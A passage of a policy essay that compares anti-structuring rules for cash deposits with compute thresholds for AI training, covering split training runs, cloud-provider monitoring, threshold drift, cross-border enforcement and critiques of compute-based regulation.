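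### Why a model is harder to return

These safeguards come from cases about money, which the government can hold and later return. But a developer can copy a finished model in hours, so seizing one copy may leave others in use, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A regulator that waits for a hearing may therefore be too late to stop the model from being copied or released.

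That is a good argument for letting a regulator act quickly against a banned run, but the best time to act is before the model is finished. The provider could save the partly trained model, block downloads and pause the job. If the suspicion proved wrong, training could resume from the saved copy. The developer would still lose time and perhaps its place in the queue for chips, so the pause should be short and the regulator should need more than a suspicious pattern to order one.

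The argument is much weaker for laws like California's, which require a developer to publish reports but don't ban any model for its size. A developer that missed a report can still file it and pay a fine, so a regulator could question the developer while the training continued.

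## Where the comparison between cash and compute holds and where it fails

Using cash law as a model for AI law is an argument by analogy. Splitting a training run resembles splitting a cash deposit, so rules that work against one should work against the other. For that to follow, cash and compute have to be alike in six ways:

1. The pieces add up to the whole.
2. The pieces pass through intermediaries that can see them.
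3. The people to watch are few enough for a regulator to watch.
4. The threshold keeps its meaning over time.
5. The rules hold across borders.
6. Catching a violation late still does some good.

Cash doesn't pass all of these tests. Banks have millions of depositors to watch, and inflation has been reducing the real value of the $10,000 threshold for half a century. Compute is easier to regulate than cash in some respects.

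### Adding up the pieces

Two deposits of $6,000 add up to $12,000 regardless of the branch or the time between them, but the computation in separate jobs adds up only if one job uses the results of another. A company that trains ten separate small models, for example, doesn't end up with a large one.

Connecting the jobs is easy if they run one after another, but parallel jobs normally have to keep exchanging updates. Each 800-gigabyte update in the earlier example would take 64 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, so a million of them would take two years. Developers can exchange updates less often, but they may end up with a worse model or need more computation.

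This difference mostly helps the regulator. Often nothing connects two cash deposits except the person behind them, so a bank has to infer the link from names, dates and amounts. The jobs in a split training run are linked by the model they pass on or the updates they exchange, and an inspector can look for both.

### Who can see the computation

A customer who wants cash in a bank account has to hand it to a bank, but a developer can buy chips instead of renting them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Two of the five, Google and Meta, are also leading AI developers.

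Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used. The table combines this ownership information with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which covers the five developers that probably have the most compute.

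| Developer | Main source of compute | Outside cloud company that could monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Owned by its parent company | No |
| Meta | Mostly owned, with some rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | For the rented part only |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centers, now part of SpaceX | No |

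Requiring cloud companies to monitor their customers would therefore cover most of the computation at two of these developers. Google supplies its own computing, so it is more like a depositor that owns its bank.

Even rented compute can be hard for a single provider to track. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the prospectus Anthropic published in October for its stock market listing. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among different chips at different cloud companies, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. One of the largest customers therefore already splits its computing for ordinary business reasons, and no provider sees the total.

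These providers also have conflicts of interest that banks seldom have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, and the prospectus warns that they may "gain insight" into its need for compute and use it in their own planning. A duty to monitor Anthropic would give them a reason to look more closely at a rival. All three have also invested heavily in Anthropic, so they have a reason to overlook problems there.

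Anthropic has begun to rely less on these companies through a program called Anthropic Direct. The trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic leases chips directly and has other companies run the buildings. The first such facility opened this year. Its operator can count machines and measure electricity but may have no billing records for individual jobs. OpenAI is discussing a similar arrangement for chips of its own design, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*, though those chips are for running finished models, not training them.

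An owner that nobody monitors can also become a provider able to monitor a customer. This happened this year when xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center with the capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

A developer with its own data centers still leaves records with its suppliers. An investigator could use those records to find a data center and estimate its capacity, but not to determine how many operations went into a particular model. For that, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own figures and check them by inspection.

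### How many developers there are to watch

No regulator can get to know the millions of people who deposit cash, so the cash system depends on automatic reports and software that looks for patterns.

Far fewer companies can train a frontier model. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. Probably a few dozen developers at most could pay for one, though there is no official count. An agency that assigned five people to each of 30 companies would need 150 staff.

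Because there are so few companies, a regulator could replace much of the guesswork with regular contact. Barnett suggests outside audits, interviews with employees, and resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American power plants. A resident inspector could ask why a run moved to a second provider and check the answer against the training logs. A bank can also ask a customer about a deposit, but it can't station an inspector at every business that deposits cash.

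One objection is that a company regulators don't know about may be the one that hides a run. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest probably runs smaller language models, recommendation systems and other ordinary work, but that still leaves plenty of capacity for an unknown developer. Resident inspectors won't find that developer, though chip records and reports from cloud companies might.

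The number of developers will also grow if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $37 million in five years. Prices don't always fall, though, and rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026 because of strong demand. Having few developers to cover is an advantage only of high thresholds, since a threshold of 10^24 operations would bring in universities and many start-ups.

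### How the cash threshold has drifted

By GAO's inflation figures, $10,000 in 2023 bought about as much as $1,370 did in 1972, when the Treasury set the threshold. Filings of currency transaction reports (CTRs) rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably accounts for part of the increase, and better software for adding up transactions also contributed.

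The House bill to raise the threshold to $30,000 has a Senate counterpart, the STREAMLINE Act, which would also double the usual $5,000 minimum for suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (Senator Kennedy's office, 2025). In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the CTR threshold. She said the question was under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership," Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who discussed higher thresholds in September, said the department might also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS.

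GAO estimates that 76 percent of the law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports think a higher reporting threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent think a lower one would help. Homeland Security investigators expected a higher threshold to make it harder to prove that a suspect in a structuring case knew about the threshold.

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) supports the investigators' case with figures on smaller reports. Among investigations that began with a CTR alone, 67 to 74 percent, depending on the period, had a main subject with at least one report below $20,000 in which the bank had combined several transactions. A $20,000 threshold would have eliminated those reports. But CTRs start only about one in a hundred of the agency's investigations, so few cases could be affected.

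### How compute thresholds drift

Inflation took 51 years to reduce the value of the cash threshold by a factor of about seven. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At the fourfold rate, training compute grows by the same factor of seven in about 17 months.

The table illustrates the change with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's total compute, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips. Each chip is assumed to sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

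| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | Time for all of it to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 7 days |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 41 hours |

Computation that would have taken all of OpenAI's chips a month in 2023 would have taken them less than two days by the end of 2025. OpenAI wouldn't put every chip into one training run, though, since it also needs them for experiments and for its users.

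Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, and they may be improving much faster than the threefold a year cited earlier. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At the slow end of that range, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fast end, that drop would take less than seven months. The range is so wide that a legislator can't tell from it whether a threshold will last one year or several.

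The Treasury could correct for inflation by tying the cash threshold to a price index, but no single adjustment would fix a compute threshold. If a state raises the threshold to keep up with growing budgets, more models that are capable for their size will fall below it. If the state lowers it to keep up with more efficient algorithms, it will regulate many more small developers. California's law requires an annual review of its definitions, which is much better than leaving the threshold unchanged for 54 years, as happened with cash. But reviewers will face the same choice each year.

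### Rules across borders

Someone who can't safely deposit cash in one country can try another. The Financial Action Task Force deals with this by reviewing how well countries apply its standards. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, studies a country's laws, visits the country, and rates both the laws and how well they work in practice. The Task Force publishes the results.

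The Task Force also publishes a gray list of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them, and a black list of high-risk countries. It asks governments to take countermeasures against some black-listed countries, such as North Korea. Banks elsewhere tend to be more cautious with customers from listed countries, which can make trade and borrowing more expensive. A government therefore has a reason to comply even though the Task Force can't write its laws or fine it.

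This pressure has limits, especially for powerful countries. In 2016 the Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Congress later required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but American companies are now exempt.

Nobody reviews countries' compute rules in this way. There is no common standard to review them against, since the thresholds differ by a factor of ten between Europe and the American states. Barnett thinks a serious international limit on training would need verification that rival governments trust. Like Rahman, he cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. Military data centers would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Barnett accepts that world leaders are unlikely to agree to this today.

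The concentrated ownership of hardware makes up for some of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. American law alone can reach the owners of most of the hardware, wherever it is located.

But a small share of the total can still train a very large model. Five percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to about a million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in three days if they all worked on one run. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch cites one very uncertain estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. If these were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

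### When detection comes late

Investigators can often still act on split cash years later. The reports stay in FinCEN's database, the money may have gone into a house or another account, and a court can order the owner to give it up or repay victims. The IRS says its recent investigations that used bank reports led to $498 million in restitution.

Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so a finished model is much easier to hide than a training run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which would fit on one hard drive and take a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second.

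Deleting a model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Training normally spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way. A developer could delete all of them and still have no way to prove it. Barnett calls proving deletion an unsolved problem, and it would matter most between governments that don't trust each other.

A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report. In that time, a developer would complete 30% of a 100-day training run, so a compute regulator would need shorter deadlines.

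Late detection matters most under a ban on training above a threshold. A regulator that detects a run only after it has ended has failed at its main task of preventing it, even if it can punish the people responsible and so deter the next developer. In California, by contrast, the public can still learn something from a late transparency report.

### Dean Ball's case against compute thresholds

Some critics think thresholds on training compute are a mistake, no matter how well the law adds up the parts of a split training run. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, gives three reasons for this view in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

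The first is the drift in both directions described above. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which he says has 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

Compute has fallen less than parameter counts suggest, because developers train small models on a lot of text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a tenth of the European threshold, so Ball's point still holds. However, two models with similar benchmark scores may differ in the abilities that worry regulators.

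Ball's second reason is that training compute no longer accounts for everything a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better when it had more time to work through each question. That extra computation happens after training, so it doesn't count toward any threshold on training compute. Ball thought o1 would probably have escaped SB 1047, which lawmakers had written for the next generation of models.

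The third reason is splitting. Ball argues that if a law makes data centers identify only customers above a compute threshold, anyone who wants to avoid the check will know exactly how small to make each piece of a training run. Ball thought three or four pieces might be enough. This is a strong objection to rules that count compute by facility or customer. It is weaker against the state laws and the EU AI Act, which count compute by model, although splitting could still make a run harder to find.

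Ball wrote that training across many data centers was technically difficult, that nobody knew whether it would work across facilities with different owners, and that he wasn't very worried about leading companies using it to hide. Researchers have since trained larger models this way, though none that is publicly known comes close to the frontier.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* answers much of this criticism by limiting what the threshold is used for. The threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny," there should be a way to update it, and regulators should judge each model's risk by examining the model itself. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a threshold catches some harmless models, because tests can clear them.

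This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it, because further scrutiny can clear a model that the filter has caught but never begins for one that it has missed. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below 10^25 FLOP, but the American state laws have no such remedy.

The two sides partly agree, since Ball accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government, which is roughly what a filter does. They disagree about using thresholds in laws meant to last, and about thresholds that impose expensive duties or ban a model outright.

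### Thresholds on companies or capabilities

A law could instead apply to a company once it reaches a certain size. In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest developers as companies, with their spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Splitting a run would then be pointless for a large developer. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and that total would exceed a threshold of, say, $1 billion a year however the company divided its training jobs.

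Owners can structure around a company threshold by dividing the company, so a law would need to count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for its $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can train. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model while staying below any revenue threshold. Spending is a better guide, but neither measure would catch a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

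A capability threshold would address what lawmakers worry about, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Splitting the training doesn't change the result of a capability test. But nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball doubts that even the developer would know what a planned model could do, and Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities. A capability threshold therefore can't replace a compute threshold in a law meant to take effect before training begins.

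Combining the measures covers more of these gaps. A law could use compute to decide which planned runs to examine, tests to decide which duties apply to a finished model, and company size to decide who must meet the more expensive duties. The final version of SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Ball notes that a cost test in effect raises the compute threshold as prices fall. This protects small developers but also exempts more of the efficient models, so it addresses only one of the two kinds of drift.

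### What carries over from each financial answer

The table applies these comparisons to the three ways in which cash law responds to splitting.

| Financial answer | What transfers | What needs changing | What does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rules | Adding the pieces together before comparing them with the threshold | Count by model; say how to treat merged models and successive developers; review the threshold often | The one-day window, and the assumption that any two pieces add up |
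| Reports of suspicious patterns | Checks on who customers are and who owns them; sharing records among providers | Deadlines of days, with questions to the developer before any penalty; inspection of developers that own their hardware | Reliance on an independent intermediary for every large customer |
| A crime of splitting | Liability for deliberate evasion and for knowingly helping with it | Require a total above the threshold and proof that the developer had no ordinary reason to split the work; begin with fines | Proof of purpose from the pattern alone, and confiscation as a remedy after the fact |
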